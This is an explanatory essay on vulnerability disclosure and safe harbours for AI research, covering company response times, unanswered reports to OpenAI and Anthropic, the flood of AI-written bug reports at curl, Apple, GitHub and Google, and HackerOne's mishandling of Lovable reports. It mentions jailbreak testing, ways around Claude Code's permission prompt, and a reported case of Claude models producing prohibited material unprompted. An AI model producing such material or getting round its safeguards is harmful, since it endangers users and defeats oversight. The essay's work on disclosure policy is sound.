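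Permission matters legally because anti-hacking laws often depend on it. The main US federal one, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, depends on whether a person had authorisation to access a computer, which a company can give in advance. GitHub, which hosts software projects, promises about as much as a company can about its own behaviour. It calls research that follows its bounty policy "authorized" under that act and other computer-use laws. It promises not to sue, seek criminal action or notify the police over accidental or good-faith violations of the policy. It also waives claims under US copyright law against researchers who get around its technical protections, and grants a limited exemption from its site rules.

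A company cannot promise researchers that prosecutors won't charge them. In the United States, the Department of Justice reduced that risk in May 2022 by directing federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. To qualify, a person must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, try to avoid harm, and use the findings mainly to make that type of product or its users safer. Breaking a website's terms of service is not enough by itself for a charge. Looking for vulnerabilities to extort the owner does not count as good faith, even if the person calls it research.

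The 2022 policy binds federal prosecutors but does not stop a company from suing, as a law firm points out in a note on JD Supra. It also refers to security flaws, so someone who tests whether a hiring model marks down older applicants might not be covered. HackerOne asked the department how the policy applies to AI. HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the department's language "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

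For many AI researchers, losing an account is a more immediate worry than prison, because they need accounts to use the leading models and a company can close one without going to court. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reported that companies had suspended researchers without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. They also described people who chose less sensitive topics, delayed publication or shared findings only with close contacts, based on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues. These accounts come from people who wanted the rules changed, and they do not show how common the problem was.

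"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes that companies offer researchers two kinds of protection. A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue them, and a technical safe harbour protects their accounts from moderation and suspension. The technical kind is difficult to provide because a researcher testing whether a model will explain how to make a weapon looks just like someone who wants the weapon. The paper suggests letting trusted universities or non-profit organisations decide who counts as a researcher, or giving suspended researchers a transparent appeal.

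Anthropic's bug bounty already uses a simpler method, requiring researchers to open their test accounts with a HackerOne email address and mark their requests with their HackerOne name. A company that recognises researchers' traffic this way could also exempt it from automatic bans, although Anthropic's policy does not promise this.

Anthropic's safe harbour is narrower than GitHub's in other respects. It protects a person who has made a good-faith effort to follow the policy "in our sole determination", so Anthropic alone decides whether its promise applies. Researchers must also comply with all applicable laws at all times, so the safe harbour helps them little where the law is unclear. The policy covers tests for vulnerabilities but excludes adversarial testing of the models, so someone who accepts Anthropic's invitation to report jailbreaks cannot be sure that the safe harbour applies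 to the work. Under its 2024 rules, OpenAI paid no bounty for jailbreaks but explicitly extended its safe harbour to research on them. Other companies should do the same, because a company can permit research without paying for the findings.

OpenAI and Anthropic both deny protection to people who make threats or attempt extortion. That is reasonable, but after the Eurostar case a careful company would add to its policy that asking again for a reply, or announcing a publication date, is not a threat.

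### HackerOne's safe harbour for AI research

In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text that its customers can adopt. A company that adopts it recognises good-faith AI research as authorised and promises not to take legal action over it. The company also grants limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service and agrees to support researchers if someone else makes a claim over authorised work. The text supplements HackerOne's 2022 Gold Standard Safe Harbor, which covers ordinary security research.

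The AI version of HackerOne's safe harbour covers work that the older Gold Standard version may miss, such as testing how a model behaves, trying to get past its safeguards and looking for unintended output. According to HackerOne's guidance, new programmes get the Gold Standard text by default, but the company has to switch on the AI text itself. After that, only HackerOne's staff can switch it off. A badge on the company's page shows researchers that the AI text applies. Switching it on doesn't change the programme's scope, so a company can still leave its chatbot out of scope.

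HackerOne also says that a good safe harbour should protect good-faith research from the beginning, even if the researcher had not yet accepted any terms. A company should not decide alone whether somebody acted in good faith, and if the two sides disagree, they should look to common practice in the field. Nor should the company withdraw protection because of a later dispute. To follow these principles, Anthropic would have to drop its "sole determination" wording. In HackerOne's record of Anthropic's May 2026 policy, the fields for both standard texts are empty, which suggests that Anthropic relies on its own wording.

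The standard text covers only AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. The shop in the example could permit tests of its refund tool but could not stop its model supplier from closing a researcher's account. Agents make it harder to get full permission, because a single test may involve a mailbox from one company, a calendar from another and a model from a third. OpenAI requires people who test such connections for its safety bounty to follow the other companies' terms. A researcher may therefore need several permissions for one experiment, or a set of dummy services that the company builds for testing.

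A company can also withdraw a safe harbour in its policy whenever it wants. Anthropic limits this problem by keeping the old rules for vulnerabilities disclosed before a change. Legislation would be more durable, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that companies can offer much of the protection by contract before any law exists. It recommends that companies promise not to retaliate against researchers who report flaws, provided the researchers disclose responsibly and don't misuse sensitive information. In a dispute, the researchers would have to show that they had met these conditions.

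### The 2025 proposals for AI flaws

HackerOne's sources for its AI text include *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre, Klyman and 32 co-authors from universities, companies and non-profit organisations. The paper names three obstacles to fixing AI flaws: researchers have no habit of reporting them, companies have few programmes to receive the reports, and outside testers lack legal protection. It calls for the AI industry to adopt standard reports, disclosure programmes and safe harbours from software security.

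A standard flaw report would state which system the reporter tested and when, how to reproduce the behaviour, and which policy it breaks. Companies would accept reports of safety and trustworthiness flaws as well as security flaws, and could pay for some of them. Longpre and Appel's summary also makes the safe harbour depend less on the company's opinion, because the company would not take legal action without evidence that the researcher had broken its rules of engagement.

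This would help with many AI companies' existing terms of service. Cohen and Sherrets note in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* that these terms often prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", and that a broad reading of them can deter researchers. To measure how often a flaw appears, a researcher must use a program to send a chatbot a thousand test questions, which could count as automatic data collection. Cohen and Sherrets co-wrote the 2025 paper, and their employer, HackerOne, sells disclosure programmes, so it would gain if companies followed the advice.

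The most ambitious proposal was an AI Disclosure Coordination Center. Researchers would send it one report, and it would pass the report to every affected model developer, app maker and hosting service. For sensitive flaws, it would also set the publication date and handle companies' requests for more time. The 2026 reporting tool FLARE-AI does part of this job by letting a reporter fill in one form and have it sent to several developers, databases and coordinators. But it does not keep reports on its own servers by default, and reporters still have to chase replies and agree on a publication date themselves.

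## Answering in time, and why reports go unanswered

A reporter who has sent a report to the right place waits for four things: a reply from a person, a triage decision, a fix if the report is valid, and a closing message that gives the outcome. A company can be quick with one and slow with another, so it needs a separate time limit for each.

### The four clocks

The international standard ISO/IEC 29147 covers a company's dealings with outsiders, from receiving a report to publishing an advisory, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers the investigation and repair inside the company. Binding Operational Directive 20-01 is more useful for numerical targets. CISA issued it in 2020 to order US federal agencies to open disclosure programmes. CISA recommends that agencies acknowledge a report within three business days, complete a first assessment within seven days, and resolve the problem and tell the reporter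 the outcome within 90 days, or longer in complicated cases. The directive does not bind private companies, but they could adopt the same targets.

Organisations that assign CVE identifiers for their own products have a stricter limit in emergencies and must respond to some critical vulnerabilities within 72 hours, as Stenberg (2026) notes in *What the bliss taught us*. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet.

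Anthropic publicly commits to a first reply within three business days, according to the website clawdbytes. For years, Microsoft told reporters in the standard security notice for its open-source projects to expect a response within 24 hours and to write again if none came. In 2025, an OpenAI security employee described the company's goal as "a reasonable response to reports" without specifying a time, in a discussion reproduced by frontpage. Without a deadline, a reporter can't tell when a reply is overdue, as they could after four business days of silence from Anthropic.

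An automatic receipt does not stop any of the four clocks. It proves only that a server accepted the message, as Eurostar's old mailbox accepted Donald's email. A useful first reply comes from a person who has read enough of the report to say what it is about. It gives a reference number, the name or role of whoever is responsible, and a date for the triage decision. That date may be a month away. Most reporters will accept the wait if they know about it, and those who won't will at least say so early.

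Companies that publish response times usually give a median, which can hide the reports they never answered. Suppose a company receives 100 reports, answers 60 within two days and ignores the other 40. Its median response time is two days or less. If it counts only the reports it answered, it could ignore 400 more without changing the median. The share of all reports that got a human reply within the time limit, here 60%, is more informative, and so is the age of the oldest open report.

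Directive 20-01 partly addresses this problem by having agencies give the number of valid reports still open after 90 days, as well as median times. But that count may also miss unread reports, because nobody has found them valid yet.

### Six weeks at OpenAI

In 2025 a researcher with the username requilence told OpenAI about what looked like a leak of other people's ChatGPT conversations. The researcher's account and OpenAI's answer are both in frontpage's copy of the Hacker News thread. By the researcher's account, OpenAI sent an automatic reply on 29 May and nothing more. The researcher had avoided OpenAI's bug bounty because its terms would have prevented publication even after a fix. After 45 days, the researcher published a warning without the technical details.

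The evidence was a set of responses from OpenAI's system, in several languages, that read like answers to somebody else's questions. One contained financial figures for a little-known company, and the researcher said the figures were real. Other people in the thread pointed out that a language model can invent a convincing answer to a question nobody asked. They also asked how the researcher had checked figures that were supposedly private.

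OpenAI's security employee then explained in the thread that when someone submitted a recording that was too long for the transcription service, the software discarded the entire input. The model received an empty request and made up a reply. The employee said that the responses contained no other user's data and that OpenAI was fixing the bug. The employee also admitted, "We took a while to respond to this."

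OpenAI's explanation is more plausible than a leak, because other models also produce fluent text when given nothing to answer. The researcher had found a real bug but misjudged what it was. Only OpenAI could settle the matter by checking its records, so its silence did more damage than it would have if outsiders could have tested the flaw. A short explanation in June might have prevented a public warning telling users to stop sharing sensitive data with ChatGPT.

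### Ninety-four days at Anthropic

A 2026 complaint about Anthropic is harder to judge. According to a summary by clawdbytes, a researcher called Malinor published a record of spending 94 days trying to report a flaw in the Claude models. Malinor says the models produced prohibited material that the user had not asked for, including child sexual abuse material and information about weapons of mass destruction.

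Malinor sent the first report on 17 February. Anthropic's automatic routing pointed to an email address for model safety problems, and Malinor says nobody replied from that address. On 27 February, eight business days after the report, a member of Anthropic's Safeguards staff wrote twice within about sixteen minutes. In the first message, they called the report "feedback and thoughtful suggestions", and in the second they passed it to a security team without naming anyone there. Malinor heard nothing more of substance. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April, and Malinor reported the same problem in the new model three days later and again got no reply.

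This is only Malinor's side of the story, and the clawdbytes summary takes that side throughout. HackerOne did respond to two of Malinor's reports by dismissing them, and a rejection counts as an answer even if the reporter thinks it is wrong. Malinor also contacted Anthropic and regulators through fourteen channels, which may have made things worse, since each team that receives a copy can assume that another team is dealing with it. The severity of the flaw remains uncertain because Malinor offers technical verification only to approved institutions. But if the dates are right, Anthropic missed its own deadline for a first reply, and the report was lost when one team passed it to another.

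### Wrong inbox, no owner, two teams

Some reports go to an address that nobody reads, or whose owner will not act on them. Curl does not accept vulnerability reports by email, and when one arrived at Stenberg's private address during a break in July 2026, he ignored it. He had announced the break in advance, but a reporter who missed the announcement would have seen only that nobody replied. An automatic reply is useful if it says the message went to the wrong place and links to the right one.

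A report can also reach the correct inbox without anyone being responsible for it, as probably happened at Eurostar. A company can easily prevent this by assigning every report to a person on arrival and setting its tracking software to alert that person's manager when a deadline passes.

Reports to AI companies can also go unanswered because safety and security are often separate teams. If a report describes text that makes a model give dangerous advice, the security engineers may leave it to the safety team because they see no broken security boundary, while the safety team leaves it to them because the title contains the word "vulnerability". Malinor's account fits this pattern. The team that forwards a report should stay responsible for it until a named person on the other team accepts it, and the reporter should be told who that person is.

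Maintainers sometimes choose not to answer a report. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Bachmeyer (2026) warned people who send AI-written reports to open-source projects not to expect a reply to an invalid report, because most maintainers have probably stopped sending them. This saves maintainers time, but if they mistake a valid report for an invalid one, the reporter will never learn that they looked at it.

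### What happened at curl

Even a company with the right inbox, an owner for every report and one combined team can fall behind if it receives too many reports. Submissions to Bugcrowd, which receives reports for OpenAI, more than quadrupled during three weeks in March 2026, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. Most were false or low quality.

Curl's maintainers have described the same flood of reports in unusual detail. Curl is not an AI product. It runs in phones, cars and televisions, with perhaps thirty billion installations worldwide, and a small team handles its security reports. Its bounty program began in 2019 and had paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities by the time it ended, as Stenberg recounts in *The pressure* and related posts. In the early years, more than 15% of submissions were real vulnerabilities. From 2025, fewer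 than 5% were, largely because people were submitting problems that a language model had made up. Stenberg (2025) wrote in *[Daniel's week] December 20, 2025* that twelve reports arrived in one week that December and the team confirmed none of them.

False reports take a lot of time to disprove. According to coclaw, Stenberg estimated in July 2025 that each one occupied three or four people for 30 minutes to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. If one report in twenty is real, the team spends 30 to 240 hours for every vulnerability it confirms.

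Curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. By April the share of real vulnerabilities was back to about 15 or 16%, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of another of Stenberg's posts. Ending the payments probably helped but can't fully explain the recovery. HackerOne's figures showed no similar rise in 2025 at Ruby, Node and Rails, which also paid bounties, and AI tools were getting better at finding real flaws during the same months.

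The improvement in quality did not reduce the work. Stenberg says in *curl on OSS-Scanner* and other posts from the autumn that made-up reports have practically disappeared since spring 2026 and that the problem is now "high volume, high quality". By May, reports were arriving four to five times as fast as in 2024. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026* that curl received 18 reports in 24 hours on one public holiday that month, as many as it used to get in two months.

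Stenberg (2026) then announced in *curl summer of bliss* that curl would accept no vulnerability reports from 1 July until 3 August, except from customers with paid support contracts. The team rested and caught up on other work, no emergency came up, and Stenberg thought the pause was possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The pause went well partly because of lucky timing. On 15 September a researcher at Anthropic reported a flaw that could, under rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a curl user's machine. The team confirmed it within hours and released a fix on 14 October. If the researcher had found the flaw in early July, they would have had to wait a month just to report it.

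Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report minor and medium flaws publicly on its GitHub page and to use the private channel only for serious ones. Over 90% of recent submissions were below the serious level. Anyone can now help assess these reports, but attackers can also read about a flaw before the fix is released. Stenberg regrets this but sees no way to avoid it.

Accurate reports can still overwhelm a team. Curl had signed up for Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source software for vulnerabilities, and on 5 November the project received 45 reports in one email. The maintainers judged that five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs and three were not bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the weakness it described. Although 41 of the reports identified something worth fixing, only five needed the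 urgency of a security report. Eleven of the bugs were still outstanding when Stenberg wrote about them.

### How GitHub, Apple and Google restricted reports

Larger organisations have more staff than curl, but they have also started to restrict who can report and what a report must contain.

GitHub's first step was to require a working demonstration of the harm. It treated a report that said only what a weakness "could lead to" as incomplete. Researchers could use AI tools as long as they checked the output themselves. Requiring a demonstration divides the work fairly, because the person who claims to have found a flaw is usually in the best position to demonstrate it. But it excludes suspicions that only the company can safely check, such as Donald's about Eurostar's conversation identifiers.

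The queue was still growing in July, when GitHub (2026) limited submissions from newcomers and began giving proven researchers priority. Researchers without a good enough record get up to four initial submissions. Those who have found one critical, two high, four medium or seven low-severity flaws can join an invited group that gets faster replies and more money. GitHub cut public payouts by at least half at every severity level, according to *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026) in The Hacker News, a security news site unrelated to the forum where OpenAI replied. A critical flaw now earns $10,000 in the public programme and at least $30,000 in the invited one. Past accuracy is a reasonable guide to whose report to open first, but a newcomer who finds a critical flaw waits longer and earns at most a third of what an invited researcher would.

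Apple limits how many reports one researcher can have open at a time. The limit became news in August 2026, and Apple has not disclosed the number. *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood* (Ticong, 2026) attributes the limit to unchecked AI findings that had flooded the review queue. Apple also asks for a working exploit and tells researchers to avoid lengthy AI-written descriptions. Its *Terms and Conditions* allow it to expel people who repeatedly send AI-generated reports that no human has checked.

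The security start-up Bynario used ChatGPT to find more than 50 bugs in macOS in three weeks, according to MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026). One allowed unrestricted access to a Mac, but Bynario could not report it because it had reached Apple's limit on open reports. Apple contacted the firm after the Financial Times asked about the case.

Apple defends the limit by saying that researchers "can easily request an increase to that limit at any time", according to 9to5Mac. It is unclear from the coverage whether Bynario asked for one. A firm that finds 50 bugs in three weeks is also the kind of reporter a limit is meant to slow down. But the limit counts a trivial bug and a flaw that allows a complete takeover of a computer as one report each, so it needs an exception for serious flaws. The submission form should offer that exception when the limit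 blocks a report.

Google has gone furthest in restricting reports. Its open-source bounty programme covers software such as the Go programming language and pays between $100 and $31,337. In March 2026 it began to require stronger proof for some reports (CSO Online, *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google*, 2026). On 1 October it stopped accepting reports of vulnerabilities in the software itself. Google blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Markovic, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, 2026).

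The pause covers only part of the programme. According to *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026), Google still accepts reports about the programme's supply chain (the systems that build and distribute the software) and will process everything it received before October. Flaws closely linked to its AI products go to a separate programme that remains open. Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027 but has not promised to reopen the paused part. Until then, someone who finds a real flaw in an affected project has to show that it also affects another Google product, or write a fix and apply for a different reward.

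In the same autumn, Google complained about invalid reports and Stenberg complained about valid ones. Money may be one reason for the difference, since curl no longer pays for reports and Google did. A company should look at its own queue before choosing a filter, because requiring proof screens out many invented flaws but few real, trivial ones.

Another proposal is to let AI sort the reports. In the discussion that Bachmeyer joined, a company selling AI services called this trivial and extremely effective. Bachmeyer replied that a filter can discard a report of a real flaw, leaving the flaw unfixed, and that the model doing the sorting may be the same one that generated the false report. This is a good argument against letting a model reject reports that no person has read, but a weaker one against using a model to find duplicates or suggest which report a person should open first.

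### A queue of forty reports a week

Suppose a company receives 40 reports a week and has enough staff to handle 30, in the order they arrive. The backlog grows by ten a week. After 12 weeks, 120 reports are waiting, and a new one waits four weeks before anyone opens it. If the company has promised a human reply within three business days and replies only when it opens a report, it starts breaking that promise before the end of the second week, when the backlog passes the 18 reports the team can handle in three days.

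Now suppose the company requires a working proof. Assume six of the 40 weekly reports are real, which is about curl's rate, and the rule keeps out half of the other 34 but also one of the real ones. If rejecting those 18 takes no time, 22 reports a week remain, so the backlog shrinks by eight a week and is gone after 15 weeks. By then the company has also turned away 15 real flaws. The benefit may shrink over time, because Stenberg finds that AI-written reports now often include good demonstrations, which used to be a hard part of the reporter's job.

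A cap on open reports has a different effect. Suppose two security firms each send eight of the 40 weekly reports, and the company allows each firm five open reports at a time. The queue shrinks to about 50 reports and stays there. The wait is now about 12 days, so each firm can file about three reports a week instead of eight. Together they hold back ten reports a week, the same number the team couldn't handle before. The backlog still grows, but the two firms now hold it, and the company can't see whether any of it is serious. If the company takes twice as long to close a report, the firms can file only half as many.

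A priority lane for trusted researchers does not reduce the backlog. Suppose the company has had one from the start, and ten of the 40 weekly reports come from trusted researchers, who get an answer within days. The company can then answer only 20 of the other 30 reports each week. After 12 weeks the backlog is still 120, but all of it is outside the lane, where a new report waits six weeks instead of four. The longer wait is worth it if the trusted researchers find most of the serious flaws.

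The company could also prioritize reports by how serious the flaw is instead of how much it trusts the reporter. Reporters tend to exaggerate, so somebody would have to skim every report on the day it arrives, but a newcomer with a critical finding would no longer wait six weeks.

Whichever filter the company chooses, it can still answer everyone. Forty short messages a week, each with a reference number and an honest estimate of the wait, would take one person a few hours.

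### Judging responsiveness from outside

An outsider who wants to judge whether a company answers reports in time can start with its policy. A responsive company states how many days it will take to send a human reply and to make a triage decision, and names a contact for reporters who have waited longer. If it publishes statistics, they should include how many reports arrived, how many got no answer and how old the oldest open report is.

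Accounts by people who filed reports are the next best evidence, especially when they include dates. They are biased towards bad experiences, because few people write about a report that the company answered on time. A single complaint proves little, but several about the same inbox or the same handover between teams are stronger evidence. It also matters whether the company replied to the complaint and whether it disputed the dates.

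Rejected reports reveal more about how well a company responds than accepted ones do, because the company has less to gain from answering them. The curl project's policy is to publish every report it has dealt with, including invalid ones, so anyone can see how long an answer took and whether the maintainers gave a reason. Companies with customer data to protect can't always publish that much, but they could publish how many reports they rejected and how long a decision typically took.

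How a company announces restrictions is another sign. Google and GitHub both gave a starting date and said what would happen to reports they had already received, and Google named other programmes to try.

Someone who has submitted a report can write again once the promised response time has passed, quote the reference number and ask who has the report. A company with a working process can answer that in a sentence, even if triage is weeks away. Nobody should send a fake report as a test, because it would lengthen the queue for real ones.

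## Letting another firm receive the reports

A company that can't keep up with its reports can hire an intake provider to read them first. The provider's analysts do this all day and may be much quicker at it than a small security team. Under this arrangement, the analysts can close a report that nobody at the company has seen.

### What an intake provider does and cannot know

When HackerOne manages a company's programme, every report goes to HackerOne's analysts first, according to its *The View from the Other Side*. They remove duplicates, reports that do not apply, and reports they label "informative", which may be accurate but do not call for a fix. The company's staff get the rest. HackerOne says its analysts write an internal summary for each of these, with the steps to reproduce the flaw and the harm it could do, and suggest a severity score and a payment. HackerOne asks companies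 to check their inbox daily and aims for them to answer its analysts within two business days.

The best reason to hire a provider is that it takes over so much work. Stenberg wrote during the 2026 surge that he was spending almost all his days on curl's security reports. A provider could have reproduced the reported behaviour and found the duplicates for him. Providers also have staff in several time zones, and many researchers already have accounts with them.

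However, a provider's analysts have little time to get to know any one product. HackerOne's *Triage 101* states that over 40 analysts handle more than 200,000 reports a year. With 40 analysts, 200,000 reports and 250 eight-hour working days, each analyst would handle 20 reports a day, an average of 24 minutes each. The actual time varies a lot, since an analyst can close an obviously empty report in seconds and AI tools now do part of the work.

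More time would not fully solve the problem. An analyst can test whether one user can read another user's chats, but only the company knows whether it meant to allow that. HackerOne's *Hai Triage* describes a setup period of a few weeks in which HackerOne learns the customer's products, scope and preferences for handling reports. The product keeps changing after that, but the analysts' instructions stay the same unless someone at the company updates them.

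AI triage tools have the same weakness. Anthropic's *HackerOne’s Hai accelerates vulnerability validation by 75% with Claude* says that HackerOne's assistant tailors its recommendations to each customer's policy and past data. If the policy is out of date and analysts have closed valid reports because of it, both sources are wrong in the same way. Some customers get a fixed group of analysts, an option listed in HackerOne's *Triage Services*. Those analysts can learn the product better, but they still depend on the company to tell them what it intends.

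Companies also tend not to notice when a provider closes a valid report, because they never hear about it. They do notice when an invalid report gets through, because their engineers waste an afternoon on it and complain. HackerOne advertises a customer satisfaction score of 4.71 out of 5 for triage, but that score doesn't account for mistakes customers don't know about.

The arrangement is most likely to fail when the company switches channels, as when Eurostar lost Donald's report, or when the provider's instructions go out of date, as happened at Lovable in 2026.

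### How Lovable's reports got closed

Lovable is a Swedish company whose AI builds websites and apps that users describe in a chat. The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* (2026) reported that it had eight million users and a $6.6 billion valuation. Some users paste passwords and customer details into the chat, so the chat history can be as sensitive as the app's code.

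Lovable's *Our response to the April 2026 incident* (2026), published on 22 April, gives the fullest account of what went wrong. When Lovable launched in November 2024, anyone could read the code and chat history of a "public" project. The company wanted users to learn from each other's work, and people on the free plan could not make their projects private. Many users thought "public" only meant that others could visit the finished app. Lovable blocked access to the chats and code of public projects in March 2025, and in November it made new projects private by default.

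On 3 February 2026, a change to Lovable's servers accidentally undid the block. Any Lovable user with a link to a public project could again read its code and chats. Private projects were not affected.

The first report reached HackerOne on 22 February, and other researchers reported the same problem later. HackerOne's analysts closed all the reports without passing them to Lovable's security team, because Lovable's instructions still described access to the chats of public projects as intended behaviour. The instructions had been wrong since that access was blocked in March 2025, or since Lovable gave them to HackerOne, if that was later. If Lovable had corrected them, an analyst reading the first report could have seen that a protection had stopped working.

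On 20 April, 57 days after the first report, the researcher @weezerOSINT described the flaw on X. They had opened a free account and found that they could read other customers' code and chats. One project belonged to a Danish non-profit organisation, Connected Women in AI, and its code contained the credentials for a database of real people's names, job titles and payment IDs. Lovable fixed the flaw within two hours, so the repair did not cause the eight-week delay.

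Reporters had few ways around HackerOne's decision. An August 2025 copy of Lovable's *Reporting security issues* gave an email address for security reports, but anyone who wrote to it would get instructions to submit the report on HackerOne. In February, tech entrepreneur Taimur Khan found 16 vulnerabilities in an app that Lovable hosted and promoted on its own site. Khan reported them to customer support, which closed the ticket without a reply, according to The Next Web.

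### Forty-eight days or fifty-seven

The flaw was open for 57 days after the first report, from 22 February to 20 April. The February date comes from Lovable, which could see every report. Most news coverage gave @weezerOSINT's count of 48 days, which started on 3 March. @weezerOSINT called the 3 March report the first, probably without knowing about the earlier one, because reporters on HackerOne usually cannot see each other's unpublished reports. The 57-day count is the better measure of how long Lovable's process failed. The data was exposed for longer, 76 days from the server change to the fix.

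It is less clear what happened to the 3 March report. In a post quoted by The Stack (2026), @weezerOSINT wrote that Lovable had marked it "triaged", HackerOne's status for reports its analysts have validated. If so, Lovable should have received the report, which would contradict its statement that HackerOne closed all the reports. Breached.Company (2026), a weaker source, says the report's status was duplicate and "informative". That fits Lovable's version, and a duplicate also implies an earlier report. The report's history on HackerOne would settle the question.

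The researcher also believed that Lovable had responded to the report by fixing new projects and leaving old ones exposed, because in a test a project from April 2026 couldn't be accessed and an older one could. The Stack and The Next Web repeated this conclusion. But according to Lovable's timeline, new projects became private by default in November 2025, the same month the researcher gave as the dividing line between old and new projects. The newer project was therefore probably just private, and the test doesn't show that anyone at Lovable had acted on the report.

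### Lovable's changing explanations

Lovable gave three explanations in three days. The first came several hours after the post on X, according to *Lovable denies mass data breach* (Dharampal-Hornby, 2026). The full statement is in CommunityOne's *Lovable Clarifies Public Project Chat Visibility*. Lovable wrote, "We did not suffer a data breach", and blamed unclear documentation of what "public" meant. It said that other users could no longer see the chats and that the visibility of public projects' code was "intentional behavior". It did not mention the reports on HackerOne.

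That evening Lovable apologised for the first statement. It now said that it had accidentally reopened access to the chats in February, and that the reports had led to no action because its "HackerOne partners" thought the access was intended. It did not explain why they thought this, so a reader could easily have concluded that HackerOne had misunderstood the product on its own.

In its account of 22 April, Lovable gave the missing reason: HackerOne had followed Lovable's own outdated instructions. Lovable called its first response dismissive and accepted that it was responsible for giving HackerOne accurate information. It thanked the researchers and said its process had let them down. It also changed its position on the code, now saying it had closed it off in 2025 and reopened it by mistake.

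This last correction affects how much blame HackerOne deserves. Lovable was still telling the public on 20 April that access to the code was intended, even though the whole company was focused on the problem by then. HackerOne's analysts had made much the same mistake with less information than Lovable had.

HackerOne has said very little in public. NativeFirst's *Lovable Called Their Data Leak 'Intentional Behavior.' It Got Worse From There* (2026), a post on a software developers' blog, says that HackerOne declined to comment in detail and promised to follow up after a review. The explanation therefore rests on Lovable's word, but it is fairly credible because Lovable blames itself, after first giving a more favorable account of its own conduct.

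HackerOne could still have done better. When several people independently report that strangers can read users' chats, an analyst has good reason to ask the company whether its instructions are right. Closing later reports as duplicates hides this warning, because each new report gets the same decision as the first.

Lovable promised to retrain the analysts, have its own security team recheck all the reports, and update the instructions whenever a product change affects access to user data. It also said it was making existing public projects private, except its official templates, and checking whose projects other users had viewed. Outsiders cannot easily check most of this. In June 2026, HackerOne was still managing the programme, according to the directory entry *Lovable VDP*. Lovable's security.txt file had expired on 31 May, which suggests that nobody was checking it regularly.

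### Anthropic's change of programme

On 7 May 2026, Anthropic replaced its unpaid disclosure programme with a public bug bounty. HackerOne's record of the policy pages shows the order of events. The bounty's rules appeared at 19:06 UTC. At 19:20, Anthropic (2026) closed the old programme to new reports and put its notice, with the redirect and the promise to keep triaging old reports, at the top of the page. By 19:23 it had removed the old rules, leaving only the notice.

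The new channel was therefore open before the old one closed, and anyone who followed an old link would learn where to go. Reporters with open cases knew they did not have to start again. The move was easier than Eurostar's because both of Anthropic's programmes were on HackerOne and nobody had to get reports out of a mailbox. The notice does not prove that Anthropic later answered every old report.

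HackerOne's record shows its Gold Standard Safe Harbor as active on the old programme, but the field is empty for the new one. The notice didn't mention this change, so a researcher who followed the link might not notice that only Anthropic's own promise still seemed to apply. A changeover notice should list any differences in scope, publication rules and legal protection.

### A procedure for changing channels

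The same procedure works for hiring a provider, replacing one, or taking reports back in-house. One employee should be in charge of it until the last old report is closed.

1. **List every open report.** Search the old mailbox, its spam folder, the support system and any messages to individual staff. Record when each report arrived, who is dealing with it and what the company has promised the reporter.
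2. **Open the new channel and send a test report.** Send it from an ordinary outside account and follow it until a named employee of the company has it. Label it as a test so that analysts do not spend hours on it. Send another through the old address to check the redirect.
3. **Move the open reports.** Copy the attachments and correspondence too, and keep the original dates, so that a report that has waited 40 days does not become a new one. Then compare the number of reports in the two systems. Closed reports should also move, with the reasons for closing them, because the new analysts will need them to recognise duplicates.
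4. **Write to every reporter with an open case.** Give them the new reference number and a contact at the company, and tell them they do not need to submit anything again. Ask them to reply if they have sent a report that the message does not mention. This can turn up reports that the company missed in the first step.
5. **Keep the old addresses working.** Articles and old web pages will send people there for years. An automatic reply should link to the new channel, and a person should read what still arrives for at least a year.
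6. **Update every page that mentions reporting.** These include security.txt, the disclosure policy, the help centre and the answers that support staff copy into emails.

Some reporters, like the researcher who avoided OpenAI's bounty, will not want to use the provider. A company should let them continue by email and should not make them accept the provider's terms to get an answer to a report they have already sent.

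Listing the open reports, or having a person read the old mailbox afterwards, would probably have turned up Donald's two emails to Eurostar.

### Keeping the provider's decisions accurate

Lovable's promise to update the instructions after product changes is the right starting point. Before releasing a change to who can see or do something, the developer should have to confirm that the analysts' instructions are still correct. This check would have prompted an update after the deliberate change in March 2025, so the analysts would have known that the access reported in February was wrong. It would not have caught the February accident directly, because nobody knew that access had changed.

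Every instruction to treat a behaviour as intended should have an owner and a review date. If the company publishes these instructions, researchers can also point out the ones that are wrong. Anthropic tells bounty hunters that it is working on a broad fix for ways around Claude Code's permission prompt, and that it will probably close as duplicates any reports the fix would cover. If Anthropic dropped that project, researchers who read the note would have a reason to ask about it. Anthropic also offers a small reward for reports that lead it to document a security risk.

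The company then has to check the provider's decisions. GitLab, a software company, tells its security engineers in its *HackerOne Process* to "trust but verify" HackerOne's validation. Elastic, which makes search software, scores the severity of HackerOne reports independently and compares its recommendation with past decisions on similar reports. Both methods can catch an exaggerated report, but they are less useful if HackerOne has already closed a valid one. Comparing reports with past decisions can also make a repeated mistake look correct. A researcher told GitLab in 2024 that overworked analysts sometimes closed valid reports as informative, and asked for a GitLab engineer to monitor them.

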